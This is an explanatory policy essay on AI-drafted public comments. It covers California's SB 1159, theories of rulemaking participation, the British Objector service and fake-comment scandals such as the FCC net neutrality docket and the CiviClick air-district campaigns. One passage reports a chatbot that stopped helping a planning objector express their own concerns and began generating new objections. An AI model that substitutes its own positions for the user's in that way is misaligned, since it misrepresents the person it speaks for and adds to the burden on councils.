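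Third, a new section, 8319, prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. The section sets no penalty, assigns no one to enforce it and doesn't give the person whose name was used a right to sue. In June, Cabaldon said some local-government supporters had suggested requiring people to make submissions under penalty of perjury. He refused because he didn't want to make it harder for people to prove they were human.

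Section 8319 concerns authorization and not fidelity, so it doesn't reach a comment that misstates its principal's view if she approved it.

Finally, agencies may, but don't have to, use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present. Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires developers of large generative AI systems to offer these tools. The Assembly committee's staff described them as tools for audio, images and video, so it's unclear how useful they would be for written comments.

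### Three comments under the new law

Luis, a hypothetical resident of Vacaville, has a nerve disease and can't type. He tells his AI agent what he thinks of a proposed state rule on transport for disabled people, and it writes and files one comment. The law clearly allows this. It specifically mentions assistive technology, and one comment is an ordinary number for a person to file.

It is less clear whether a comment is Luis's "own engagement" if he told the agent last winter to look after his interests and doesn't know about the rule or the comment. Cabaldon's remarks at the June hearing support both answers. He said the bill would not apply to a comment that a human being had directed even "in the most remote way possible". But he had opened the hearing by warning about agents that are only loosely connected to a goal someone has set, and that carry out tasks the person never approved.

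California's rulemaking law lets an interested person or a "duly authorized representative" comment in writing when an agency holds no hearing. A lawyer can be such a representative, but it is unclear whether an AI agent can, because the text of SB 1159 doesn't specify whether "representative" is one of the "similar terms" from which it excludes AI.

Suppose Priya's agent comments on forty dockets a month, always with her approval. Very few people comment that often, but if each comment goes to a different agency, none of the forty would notice anything unusual. The law protects a person's engagement with "a governmental agency", in the singular, so Priya could argue that each agency should count only the comments it receives. An agency could reply that "ordinary participation" means what one person ordinarily does in total. It is also unclear whose habits are ordinary, since most residents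 never comment on a regulation while some speak on every item at every council meeting.

Even if forty is too many, the law doesn't specify the consequence. Priya would lose the protection for people who use AI, but the definition excludes only AI systems, agents and robots, and she is still a human being who approved every comment. To reject her comments, an agency would have to argue that they were really her AI agent's. When DeMaio asked whether someone could use AI to make a very burdensome records request, Cabaldon replied that the bill's language no longer applied if the individual consented. That answer seems to favor Priya, but it is hard to reconcile with the limit on volume and frequency.

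The last case is a platform that files 20,000 comments for people who each clicked "agree". DeMaio asked about a very similar case, an advocacy group's portal where AI writes a letter and the person reviews it and consents to send it. Cabaldon said this was fine. He said a person could type three words into a form, let it fill in the rest and hit send. The human action would be enough even if it took one second and the person "didn't really think about it".

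All 20,000 comments count on that reading, because each person took part once. The text supports him, since it refers to "the person's own engagement", not the platform's. But the findings list mass-generated public comments among the dangers that led the Legislature to act, and a court isn't bound by what a bill's author told a committee. The result may also depend on what people agreed to. If the button appeared below the finished letter, they clearly authorized it. If they clicked "agree" on a petition or a page of terms, and the platform later wrote letters in their names, the platform may have falsely represented that they submitted something. Section 8319 would apply only if whoever used the AI knew the representation was false.

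So the law as enacted does little to protect the effort that Cabaldon began with. Twenty thousand one-second clicks show almost nothing about how much anyone cares, and they can crowd out thirty handwritten letters as much as a bot can. The law mainly requires that a person be somewhere behind the comment. In this respect it leaves more room for delegates than the bill in Congress, which would require a human check on each submission.

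Roger Niello, a Republican senator, asked in March how the bill would have prevented the incidents that prompted it. Section 8319 of the final version partly addresses his question, since it would make it unlawful to knowingly use AI to send letters in the names of people who never agreed. But it sets no penalty, so it may not deter a consultant whose client is paying for a large number of letters.

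### The objections and what the amendments answered

Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition led the opposition. They agreed that fake comments were a problem but thought the bill would give officials a new excuse to ignore people.

Oakland Privacy pointed out that people who speak at public meetings in California don't have to give their names, prove who they are or live in the area. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1159* (2026) quotes the group's fear that the government's newest response to unwelcome speech would be "you're not human, you're an AI". The group argued that officials would have no clear criteria for making this judgment, and would probably have to invade commenters' privacy to make it accurately.

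The First Amendment Coalition worried that agencies would interrogate people about whether they had used AI, which could discourage them from taking part. It was especially concerned about public records requests. A reporter or researcher who wants to know how many California agencies do a certain thing may have to send them all the same request, and AI is useful for that. The coalition thought these requests might look like automated abuse.

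Both groups also considered the bill unnecessary, because agencies can already ask people to narrow a records request that is too broad or burdensome, and city clerks have long experience with residents who turn up every day. This argument is reasonable for one persistent requester but less convincing for thousands of requests in an afternoon, since a clerk would still have to deal with each of them.

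The June amendments partly addressed this by allowing people to use AI to draft and file their own comments and requests, and by aiming the prohibition on false representation at the fraud itself. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the committee that the changes had "pretty much" resolved the group's specific privacy concerns, but she still asked for a no vote. She wanted the public records law taken out of the bill because people who request records have a right to receive something, while commenters have only a right to be heard. It stayed in. She also warned against relying on detection tools, which she said work poorly on text and have led to false accusations against college students. The First Amendment Coalition registered its opposition at the same hearing.

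The amendment only partly resolves the coalition's worry about researchers. It protects a reporter who uses AI to write one request, but a reporter who sends the same request to 400 agencies has the same difficulty with "ordinary participation" as Priya.

The law also does not help a person whom an agency mistakes for a bot. Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked in March whether a city that wrongly excluded a person might violate that person's First Amendment rights. Cabaldon acknowledged the risk and asked what recourse the other 1% have if an agency gets it right 99% of the time. He had just given the example of a city sorting 20,000 bot messages from 2,000 that a labor union had organized. With a 1% error rate, the city would wrongly exclude twenty of the union's supporters.

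He told senators that a standard or a "safe harbor" for local governments was something to work on. The final law has neither, and it provides no appeal. In June Cabaldon said that the burden would be on the agency, which had better be "airtight sure" before treating a comment as artificial. That is sensible advice, but the law doesn't specify who must prove what. A cautious city attorney may tell the clerk to accept every comment, in which case the law would change very little.

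Some supporters had doubts about stricter controls too. Sierra Club California backed the bill, but Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaign advisor, described to Planning Magazine "a race to the bottom" in which AI comments make all comments less credible and the guardrails against them discourage people from taking part.

### Petitioning and anonymous speech

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, but in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require policymakers to listen or respond to what people tell them. The right to have a comment considered therefore comes mostly from statutes, such as the ones SB 1159 amends, which a legislature can change. Declining to hear an AI system that acts for nobody seems unlikely to violate anyone's right to petition.

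Once an agency has invited the public to comment, it generally can't exclude people because of their opinions. An official with no clear criteria for spotting AI could do so secretly, or even without noticing, by examining critical comments more closely than supportive ones. A written test that applied to every comment would reduce that risk, but SB 1159 doesn't include one.

Identity checks raise the question of anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But in *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that a state may generally disclose the names of people who sign referendum petitions, partly because disclosure helps expose fraud. A public comment resembles both, since it expresses an opinion and is also a step in an official procedure. Courts might well accept a light check meant to stop fraud but reject a demand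 that every critic of a city council show identification.

California's own law is more protective in one respect. The Brown Act, which governs the meetings of local bodies, lets people comment under an alias. SB 1159 leaves that right in place, and a false name doesn't by itself violate section 8319 if a real person uses it. But a clerk who suspects that an aliased letter came from a bot has no obvious way to check without asking who wrote it. Cabaldon mentioned a biometric technology that is supposed to confirm that someone is human without identifying them, though he was not ready to endorse it.

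## The view that AI delegates widen participation

Luis, the Vacaville resident who can't type, can comment on a transport rule because his AI agent writes for him, and California's new law protects that kind of help. Supporters of AI delegates think many other citizens have a milder version of his problem. They can type but can't get through the documents, so they stay silent or send something the agency has no duty to answer.

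The documents can be very long. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency's recent revision of its limit on fine airborne particles. The agency took three years to change one number, received 700,000 comments and explained the change in a 200-page preamble. Someone with asthma who lives beside a freight yard has a direct interest in that number but probably won't read the preamble.

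### Who can write what an agency must answer

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) argues that long, technical rulemakings shut people out through **information capture**, her term for using excessive information, and the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over a rule. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives but sets almost no limit on how much people send. Groups with money therefore send many formal comments, follow-up memos, petitions to reconsider, and notices of appeal. The other participants need time and expertise to deal with each addition. Groups with less money eventually stop keeping up, and the agency hears mainly from those who remain.

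This can happen without anyone intending it. A participant can prevail by wearing opponents down, without convincing them. Wagner began with pollution and toxics rules, where the issues are technical and the people who benefit are numerous and poorly organized.

Spangher and colleagues have since measured how differently groups argue. They used language models to sort the claims in federal comments by main concern, where a claim is one specific point about a proposed rule. The table gives each group's two largest categories, leaving out a mixed "other" category.

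| Who commented | Most common concern | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Legal (67%) | Economic (13%) |
| Industry | Economic (63%) | Scientific evidence (15%) |
| Labor unions | Safety (39%) | Economic (30%) |
| Expert organizations | Health (29%) | Economic (25%) |
| Advocacy groups | Environment (44%) | Health (11%) |
| Individuals | Environment (35%) | Health (20%) |

Economic and legal claims are hard for an agency to ignore because the White House weighs the costs and benefits of major rules, and a court can strike down a rule over an unanswered legal objection. Only 7% of individuals' claims were economic and 5% legal. Spangher and colleagues conclude that individuals dilute their influence by spreading their claims across many concerns, and they regard the figures as large-scale support for Wagner.

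These figures only partly support Wagner's theory, which is mostly about the volume and cost of information, whereas the figures describe its subject matter. They also don't show that industry got its way more often. Some of the contrast arises because groups comment on different rules. When Spangher and colleagues compared groups within the same docket, the differences were less than half as large as across dockets. More than half of individuals' claims concerned the environment or health, so the problem may be less that individuals' concerns are scattered than that individuals lack the kinds of argument agencies find hardest to set aside.

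An AI delegate could supply some of that. Dana, the nurse, knows that a 7:45 bridge opening makes her late, but she probably doesn't know that the Coast Guard must also protect access for boats. A delegate that had read the docket could tell her this and suggest she point out that moving the opening to 7:30 would leave boats with just as many openings. The complaint would still be hers, but it would now address the objection the agency was most likely to raise.

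Brookings made a modest version of this argument in 2023, suggesting that generative AI might help people organize what they know into comments more likely to influence agencies. People make the same argument about courts. An essay from Georgetown Law criticizes a paper on AI-written filings by people without lawyers, partly because the paper blames them for using "the one resource they can afford".

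Wagner's theory also gives supporters of delegates a reason for caution. If the problem is too much information, software that produces pages with almost no effort could make it worse. Wagner wants participants to process their information before they pass it on. A delegate does that if it turns Dana's notes into one clear paragraph, but does the opposite if it expands them into forty pages.

### The Fourth Settlement proposal

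Caputo offers the most detailed plan for this kind of help. The title refers to three earlier arrangements, the first dating from the railroad commissions of the 1880s, by which American law tried to keep expert agencies answerable to people who couldn't follow their work. Caputo argues that AI allows a fourth, because it can make an agency's work easier to understand. For rulemaking, the plan has three layers.

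In the first, the agency publishes the proposed rule with plain-language explanations of what would change, whom it would affect, which tradeoffs the agency is making and what alternatives it considered. A chatbot answers readers' questions about their own circumstances and cites the technical document, data or assumption behind each answer so that they can check it. The explanations don't bind the agency, which still has to respond to comments on the rule itself. Dana could ask what would happen to the Royal Park Bridge between 7:30 and 8:00 and get an answer with a link to the proposed schedule.

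The second layer helps people write their comments. The system asks how the rule affects them, what they dispute, what evidence they have, what they would prefer and what they would give up to get it. It finds the parts of the record relevant to their concern and helps them put it in terms the agency must address. If someone has no relevant objection, it helps them see that.

In the third layer, the agency would use AI to group comments by issue and organize its replies around those groups. It would treat form letters as a sign of how much the public cares, but not as independent technical evidence.

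Caputo thinks existing systems can do the first layer and describes the second as more ambitious. Fixed questions might push people toward categories the agency has already thought of. The question about tradeoffs, for instance, suits only commenters who are willing to bargain, and someone who opposes live-fire weapons practice on the Great Lakes may not be. Caputo would keep an open text box for people who want one. That protects those who already know what they want to write, but it does less for the people the system is meant to help, who will mostly answer the fixed questions.

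### Whose help it is

In Caputo's plan the agency supplies the software. Others could supply it too, and it matters who they are and what they want.

An agency knows its own record better than anyone and can offer a free chatbot to everyone who comments. But it has already proposed a rule and usually wants to adopt it. Caputo calls the danger "propaganda risk". An agency can sway commenters without lying, by stressing the rule's benefits and describing the alternatives unfavorably. The proposed safeguards are a legal duty to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, outside review of a sample of the chatbot's answers, and a right to challenge the rule in court if the agency violates these requirements. Even so, it would be uncomfortable to have the Coast Guard's own software tell Dana that she has no relevant objection to the Coast Guard's rule.

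A neutral public body, such as a library service or an independent office, would have no rule of its own to defend. Holm and Goodwin (2025) list technical assistance first among their reforms for public engagement, and Wagner considers appointing advocates for interests that would otherwise go unrepresented. The practical difficulties are that the service would need funding every year, perhaps partly from the officials whose rules it helps people criticize, and would have to learn each docket from the outside.

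An advocacy group can tell people that a rule exists, which the others often can't do. It also understands the subject and may have followed it for years. But it wants comments that support its own position. If a commuters' group is campaigning for hourly openings all day, it has little reason to build a tool that asks Dana what she thinks, and her comment may leave out her point about 7:45. That could suit her if she joined the group because she trusts its judgment, but not if she came for help with her own complaint.

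A commercial service has a reason to serve its paying customers well, but it earns nothing from a customer who decides not to comment. So a company's tool may discourage too few people from commenting, while an agency's tool may discourage too many.

### Objector and the British planning system

Britain has had a commercial service of this kind since late 2025. In England, local councils decide most applications to build something or change a building's use, and neighbors can object in writing. Developers usually hire planning consultants, which most residents can't afford.

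Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, built Objector after opposing a plan to turn a building near their home into a mosque. They estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours on the process, according to a November 2025 Guardian report quoted by the staff of California's Assembly privacy committee. Objector scans a planning application and ranks possible grounds for objection as high, medium or low impact. It then produces objection letters, speeches for the planning committee and AI-generated videos to "influence councillors". Out-Law News reported that users can pay £45 for this package if the system finds valid grounds, which gives its makers a financial incentive for it to find some.

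Hannah George says the service "levels the playing field" for people who can't pay consultants, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. Its supporters see "a form of planning democracy catching up", in the words of the Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?*. The argument is strong because typically only one side of a contested application has had professional help. Bryan Boyer's *Objector* (2026), a database entry on the service, predicts that the service will disrupt planning consultants if it works.

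When Objector appeared, planning experts told Out-Law News that it was unclear how the system would be used and how it reached its results. They also feared that automated objections would overwhelm councils, which have to log and assess every objection and answer those that raise a relevant planning point.

The second fear has since partly come true. A rival, PlanningObjection.com, sells AI-written letters for £99. The RICS Land Journal, a surveyors' magazine, accepts that AI has reduced residents' disadvantage, but reports that planning officers now commonly receive large numbers of nearly identical letters full of legal claims that have little to do with the proposal. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* reports that by November 2026 real-estate lawyers were complaining of a surge in long, often meritless challenges that mixed valid grievances with invented law.

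The commentary *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a housing application in the Midlands on which one resident sent more than 500 objection emails, all apparently AI-generated. They included an error-filled 160-page "report" on the developer's 35-page transport statement. This looks a lot like the tactic Wagner described, except that an individual used it against a developer.

On another application, an objector accidentally sent the council an entire conversation with ChatGPT. The objector had first set out some concerns and got a draft that tied them to planning policy, which is the help that supporters of delegates have in mind. The objector then asked whether there was anything else, and the chatbot began supplying new objections instead of helping to express the objector's own.

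Anyone can get a similar letter from a general chatbot, so it is hard to know how much of the increase is due to Objector. The service also widens participation only among opponents, since it sells nothing to neighbors who want the new homes built or to the families who might live in them.

The government has responded by giving planners AI tools of their own. It unveiled two in June 2026 (Eichler, 2026, *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*). One is a prototype to support officers' decisions. The aim is to halve the time for householder applications from eight weeks to four, according to a post on the housing ministry's blog (MHCLG Digital, 2026, *Using AI to support planning decisions*). The ministry planned to decide at the end of the summer whether to extend testing to nine more planning authorities, and a wider rollout could follow in 2027.

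### What agency staff hope for and fear

Wider participation achieves little if officials can't take in what people send. *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson, 2026) reports on 26 interviews with staff who handle comments on environmental rules at eight state agencies in Oregon and Washington and three federal agencies. The interviews were about officials' own use of AI, not comments written by AI, but they give some idea of the people a delegate would be writing to.

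The staff hoped AI would save time, reduce errors and bias, and help them better consider the public's views. One interviewee said there was too little time to do justice to what commenters say, and expected to do "so much better with AI than I can do without it".

Staff worried that the software would be inaccurate, that its summaries would lose nuance and context, and that checking its output might take as much time as it had saved. They also worried about commenters' personal information, legal liability and whether the public would accept government use of AI. They feared for their skills and jobs, and suspected that managers would expect more work from them rather than better work. One said they were not eager to give up "my human interaction" with people whose daily lives a rule affects.

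In *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jensen similarly thought that the rule writers interviewed were trying to do the right thing. Jensen also thought that comments deserve respect because most of them reflect how people feel about government actions in their lives.

These officials seem to want to hear from the public, which is somewhat encouraging for supporters of delegates. But the 26 people who agreed to an interview may be unusually conscientious. The officials' attachment to human contact is also a reason for caution, because someone who values a commenter's own voice may be less moved by Dana's story when it arrives in the same polished prose as everyone else's.

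### Richer groups have AI too

One objection is that delegates will also help the powerful. A trade association can buy better models, run them for longer and employ experts to check the results. The gap between such groups and ordinary citizens may stay the same or grow.

Caputo replies that these groups start from a much higher level. A system that drafts good comments adds a little to what an association with twenty lawyers can do, but it gives Dana help where she had none. Free public tools in plain language would help her further.

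This is convincing if influence depends on the quality of a comment, because there is a limit to how much better a good law firm's comment can get. It is much less convincing if Wagner is right that stamina matters as much as quality, because quantity has no such limit. An association could use AI to double the number of studies it files and answer every opposing comment within a day. Dana's delegate could read all of that for her, which is a real gain, but she would still have to decide what to say about it after a twelve-hour shift.

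A limit on length would help. If everyone had ten pages, the association could no longer win by exhausting people, and AI would mostly help each side write better pages. The Irish experience suggests that such limits need care. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who decides appeals over requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026, after AI-written material made many submissions long and inaccurate. According to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), appeals must now come by post or through a web form, which has a word limit. One official pointed out that people could still paste AI text into the form. Others worried about accessibility and about people who weren't "tech savvy", since such a measure can shut out people whom delegates are supposed to bring in.

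### More comments, not necessarily more influence

The other objection is that delegates may help people submit comments without giving them any influence over the decision. PlanningObjection.com has told customers that "the more objections that a council receives, the stronger the case" for refusal, according to the blog post *War of the AI NIMBY bots (I am furious!)*. That is misleading, because English councils should decide on planning grounds such as traffic or loss of light, however many objections they receive. United States agencies don't treat comments as votes either.

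Supporters can reply that delegates would improve comments as well as increase their number. There is some evidence that persuading an agency affects the final rule. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. When an agency expressed agreement, the comment's wording reached the final rule 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when it disagreed. But these figures don't show that better drafting would have changed an agency's mind, because the successful commenters may have asked for things the agency was already willing to do.

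Good drafting also may not give a citizen's comment the same weight as a lawyer's. Caputo notes that agencies facing huge dockets give priority to sophisticated parties whose objections threaten a lawsuit. Dana's delegate can write like a lawyer, but the Coast Guard may guess that she isn't going to sue. She can still have an effect. Douglas Carlson challenged the Postal Regulatory Commission without a lawyer and won, and someone with more money may take up a good point she has put in the docket. Still, if every comment reads like a legal brief, officials will have to look for other signs of who is serious. Brookings described a worse possibility in 2023, in which officials can no longer tell valid comments from malicious ones and so discount them all.

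People may value being heard even when they don't get their way. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool called VoicesView on 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle. The tool finds and summarizes what residents have said about an issue at council meetings, and cites the original remarks. After using it, 46% agreed that their own voice was heard in local government, up from 28%. Their belief that speakers influence the council hardly changed. VoicesView doesn't write comments, so a delegate might have a different effect, but the result suggests that software can make people feel heard without persuading them that speaking influences the council. Whether this is a good thing depends on whether the council was listening.

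Delegates also enter the rulemaking process late. Wagner describes interest groups that keep up letters, calls and meetings throughout the life of a rule, including the period before the agency publishes anything. A delegate that watches the Federal Register for Dana can't tell her about a meeting that took place the year before.

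## What fake-comment cases show about consent

The case for AI delegates depends on citizens wanting the comments filed. In the best-known scandals over public comments, many of the people named as commenters had not agreed to file anything, and some did not exist. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the comments in any of the recent scandals, though journalists and lawmakers often treat them as warnings about AI.

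### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission repealed net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The proceeding drew about 22 million comments. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

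The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced nearly half of the fake comments. WNKY's *NY AG* reported that Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million to produce more than 8.5 million of them. That is about 50 cents a comment. Congress also received half a million fake letters.

The names came from lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. In a statement quoted by WBFO (2021), James accused marketing companies of "luring vulnerable individuals to their websites with freebies" and then using their identities. Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* reports that many of the resulting comments used real people's names and addresses without their knowledge or consent. Someone who types in an address to get a free sample may have agreed to receive advertising, but not to take a position on internet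 regulation.

Some of the contractors didn't try to find supporters. LCX Digital Media and Lead ID had contracts to enroll consumers in the campaign for repeal, but each made up responses for 1.5 million people, The Independent reported. A third company, Ifficient, supplied more than 840,000. In 2023, according to the Associated Press, the three agreed to pay $615,000 in penalties, which is about 16 cents a response.

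Three other companies, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, had settled in 2021 for $4.4 million. They also had to reform how they run advocacy campaigns, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. That is believable, and it shows how consent can get lost. The client wants many supporters and the contractor is paid to deliver them, so neither has much reason to check whether a particular person agreed.

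About 7.7 million comments on the other side appear to have come from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student supported net neutrality and used software to file comments under computer-generated names and addresses. Because the names were invented, the student didn't have to steal anyone's identity and had no one to ask for consent. The comments still made support look far larger than it was. A procedure that lets people report comments filed in their names, like the one ACUS recommended in 2021, could catch some of the industry's fakes but hardly any of the student's, because invented people can't report them.

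All this took four years to come out, and by then the FCC had long since repealed the rules. Reporters had uncovered part of the industry's campaign in 2019, and BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* notes that James's findings echoed their work. The kind of AI that now drafts comments played no part, because ChatGPT did not yet exist in 2017.

### 20,000 emails to an air district

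The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most agenda items get fewer than ten emails, but the district received more than 20,000 opposing the rules, and the board rejected them 7 to 5.

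A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, had hired CiviClick. His firm's clients include Sempra, whose subsidiary, the Southern California Gas Company, opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the emails, and the client relationship doesn't prove that Sempra did.

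Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, had already described the campaign in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". If so, 20,000 emails would mean at most about 4% of them took part. Klink said CiviClick had guaranteed its results. When the district amended the rules halfway through, the company ran a second round and got three times as many emails as in the first.

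The interview is advertising, so both men had reason to make the campaign sound impressive. Neither man explains in it what a person on the list saw and did before an email went out, which matters most for consent. Joining a list of advocates years earlier, perhaps over a different issue, would not count as authorizing the email. Clevinger said CiviClick had used personalized messages and "individual storytelling" instead of form letters. If people only clicked to agree, somebody else must have supplied the stories, and people might have authorized emails that did not faithfully represent them.

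The district's staff became suspicious on their own. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Several others came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address is weaker evidence than it seems, because a platform that sends email for thousands of willing people might well use one address for all of them.

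Outsiders would have had trouble noticing any of this. The South Coast AQMD's web page of comment letters lists about 850 opposing letters, a small fraction of the 20,000, in batches labeled "various". It doesn't identify any of them as CiviClick's.

It is also unclear whether AI was involved. The headline on the republished article calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger later told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalize messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, is "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district never concluded that AI had written the emails. If Clevinger is right, SB 1159's ban on faking participation would not cover the case that helped inspire the California law, because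 the ban applies only to fakes made with AI.

No one can say how much the emails mattered. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but as a consultant looking for clients, Klink had a reason to say so. The board was under other pressure too. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and the local U.S. attorney had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

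In February 2026, environmental and health advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney*, 2026). Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote around March. By then the board had sent the rules back to a committee, and staff were considering a secure website for comments.

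### Three denials in five replies

The best evidence about consent in Southern California comes from a small check by the district's cybersecurity team. The team wrote to 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had submitted a comment or authorized someone else to send one. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three said they knew nothing about them.

The district rightly refused to estimate the total number of fake emails from only five replies. Applying the rate of three in five to all 20,000 emails would give 12,000 fakes.

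Suppose first that the five people were a random sample of everyone named on the emails. If a share *p* of all the emails was false, the chance that at least three of the five would deny sending theirs is 10*p*³(1−*p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) + *p*⁵. If 15% were false, that chance would be about 2.7%, so three denials would be surprising but possible. If 95% were false, the chance of three or fewer denials would be about 2.3%.

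The 95% confidence interval for *p*, the share of emails that were false, runs from roughly 15% to 95%, so the replies are compatible with anywhere from about 3,000 to about 19,000 false emails. The interval leaves out values of *p* that would make a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% likely.

Even that range is too optimistic, because the five people who chose to answer were not a random sample of the 172 asked. The table shows three very different situations that would each produce three denials and two confirmations.

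| False emails among the 172 | Reply rate of people falsely named | Reply rate of genuine senders |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (20%) | 9% | 1.4% |
| 103 (60%) | 3% | 3% |
| 155 (90%) | 2% | 12% |

The 60% figure is correct only if both groups were equally likely to reply, and they may not have been. A person who learns that a stranger has used his name may be angry enough to write back, while a genuine sender may see no need, which would make the true share lower than 60%. But if some names or addresses were invented, as the student's were in 2017, nobody could reply, and the true share would be higher. Some denials may also be mistaken, since a person who clicked a button months earlier could easily have forgotten.

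Unless we assume something about the people who stayed silent, the check shows only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails were false. It's also unclear how staff chose the 172. If they picked the emails that looked most suspicious, the results would be even weaker evidence about the rest.

Writing to thousands more people would not have solved this if 97% had ignored the letter too. It would have been better to choose people at random and keep trying to reach them by phone or mail until most had answered. If all 172 had been chosen at random, all had answered, and 103 had denied sending anything, the interval would have been about 52% to 67%.

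The three denials still matter because, unless all three people were mistaken, somebody sent emails in their names without permission. That is a good reason for prosecutors to look at CiviClick's records. Similar complaints came from North Carolina, where two county commissioners answered emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline. The constituents named as senders hadn't sent them and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

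### Forged emails in the Bay Area

The San Francisco Bay Area case involved far fewer emails, but its evidence about consent is stronger. Board members of the Bay Area Air District, which was considering limits on pollution from home water heaters, received emails asking for more study of the rules' economic effects. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group that follows utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least ten were sent without the consent of the people named, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026).

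Ten out of 85 is 12%, but this is a minimum. It doesn't mean that the other 75 people agreed.

One of the ten was Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, who told the newspaper, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." He called it an invasion of privacy and said he felt as if someone were "cyberhacking" him. Bridget Dooling, who co-wrote Brookings' 2023 essay on AI and rulemaking, had earlier told Nextgov/FCW that it was unclear what legal harm, if any, people suffer when someone else files a comment in their name. She asked how serious that harm is compared with making it harder for everyone to comment. Clewis felt wronged, whether or not he suffered legal harm, but his complaint doesn't settle how much harder it should be for others to comment.

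The emails also went privately to board members instead of into a public docket, so Clewis could not have found his by searching for his own name. He depended on someone else to request the records and contact him.

More is known about the money here than in Southern California. The Common Sense Coalition, a group organized by a business association called the Bay Area Council, sent the emails. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the coalition used a platform called Speak4 and that the Council paid for the emails. Green also found that Chevron, a Council member, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. This donation doesn't show that Chevron paid for the emails, because the forged emails were in the news in March, before that quarter began, and the Council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

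Nobody has publicly explained how Clewis's name got onto one of the emails. He might have signed a petition that someone later treated as permission, or his details might have come from a purchased list. No published evidence shows that AI wrote the emails, although Speak4 advertises its use of AI and both the Sierra Club and Green describe the campaign as using it. A person can forge a letter without AI, using a name, an address and any short text.

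It's also hard to tell whether the emails changed anything. In the spring, staff recommended that the district delay the water heater rule by a year, and Green writes that regulators had taken note of the local pushback. But Evergreen Action, which supports the rule, praised the board for deciding on May 13 to move forward in its statement *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026).

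In March, 22 state and local officials sent a letter asking the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both California campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). An "astroturf" campaign is a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. The officials wanted to know who had funded the campaigns, whose identities had been used without consent and whether anyone had broken the law.

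### Crossroads Solar

An Ohio state board had evidence of false names in public comments before it ruled, but the false names did not change the result. Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* reports that in March 2026 the Ohio Power Siting Board denied a permit to the Crossroads Solar Grazing Center, which would have combined a 94-megawatt solar farm with sheep grazing in Morrow County. The project met every other legal requirement, but the board found that it did not serve the public interest because of "consistent and substantial opposition" from local governments and residents.

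The news site Canary Media had reviewed the comments and found dozens in which people had apparently lied about their names or about living in the county. Others were duplicates or anonymous. The board acknowledged these concerns but said the opposition was substantial anyway.

Nobody has identified a sponsor or explained where the names came from, and Kowalski doesn't mention AI. Some of the comments may not have misrepresented anyone's opinion, because a resident afraid of quarreling with neighbors might use a false name to say something sincere. A false claim to live in Morrow County is more serious, because the board was trying to judge local opinion.

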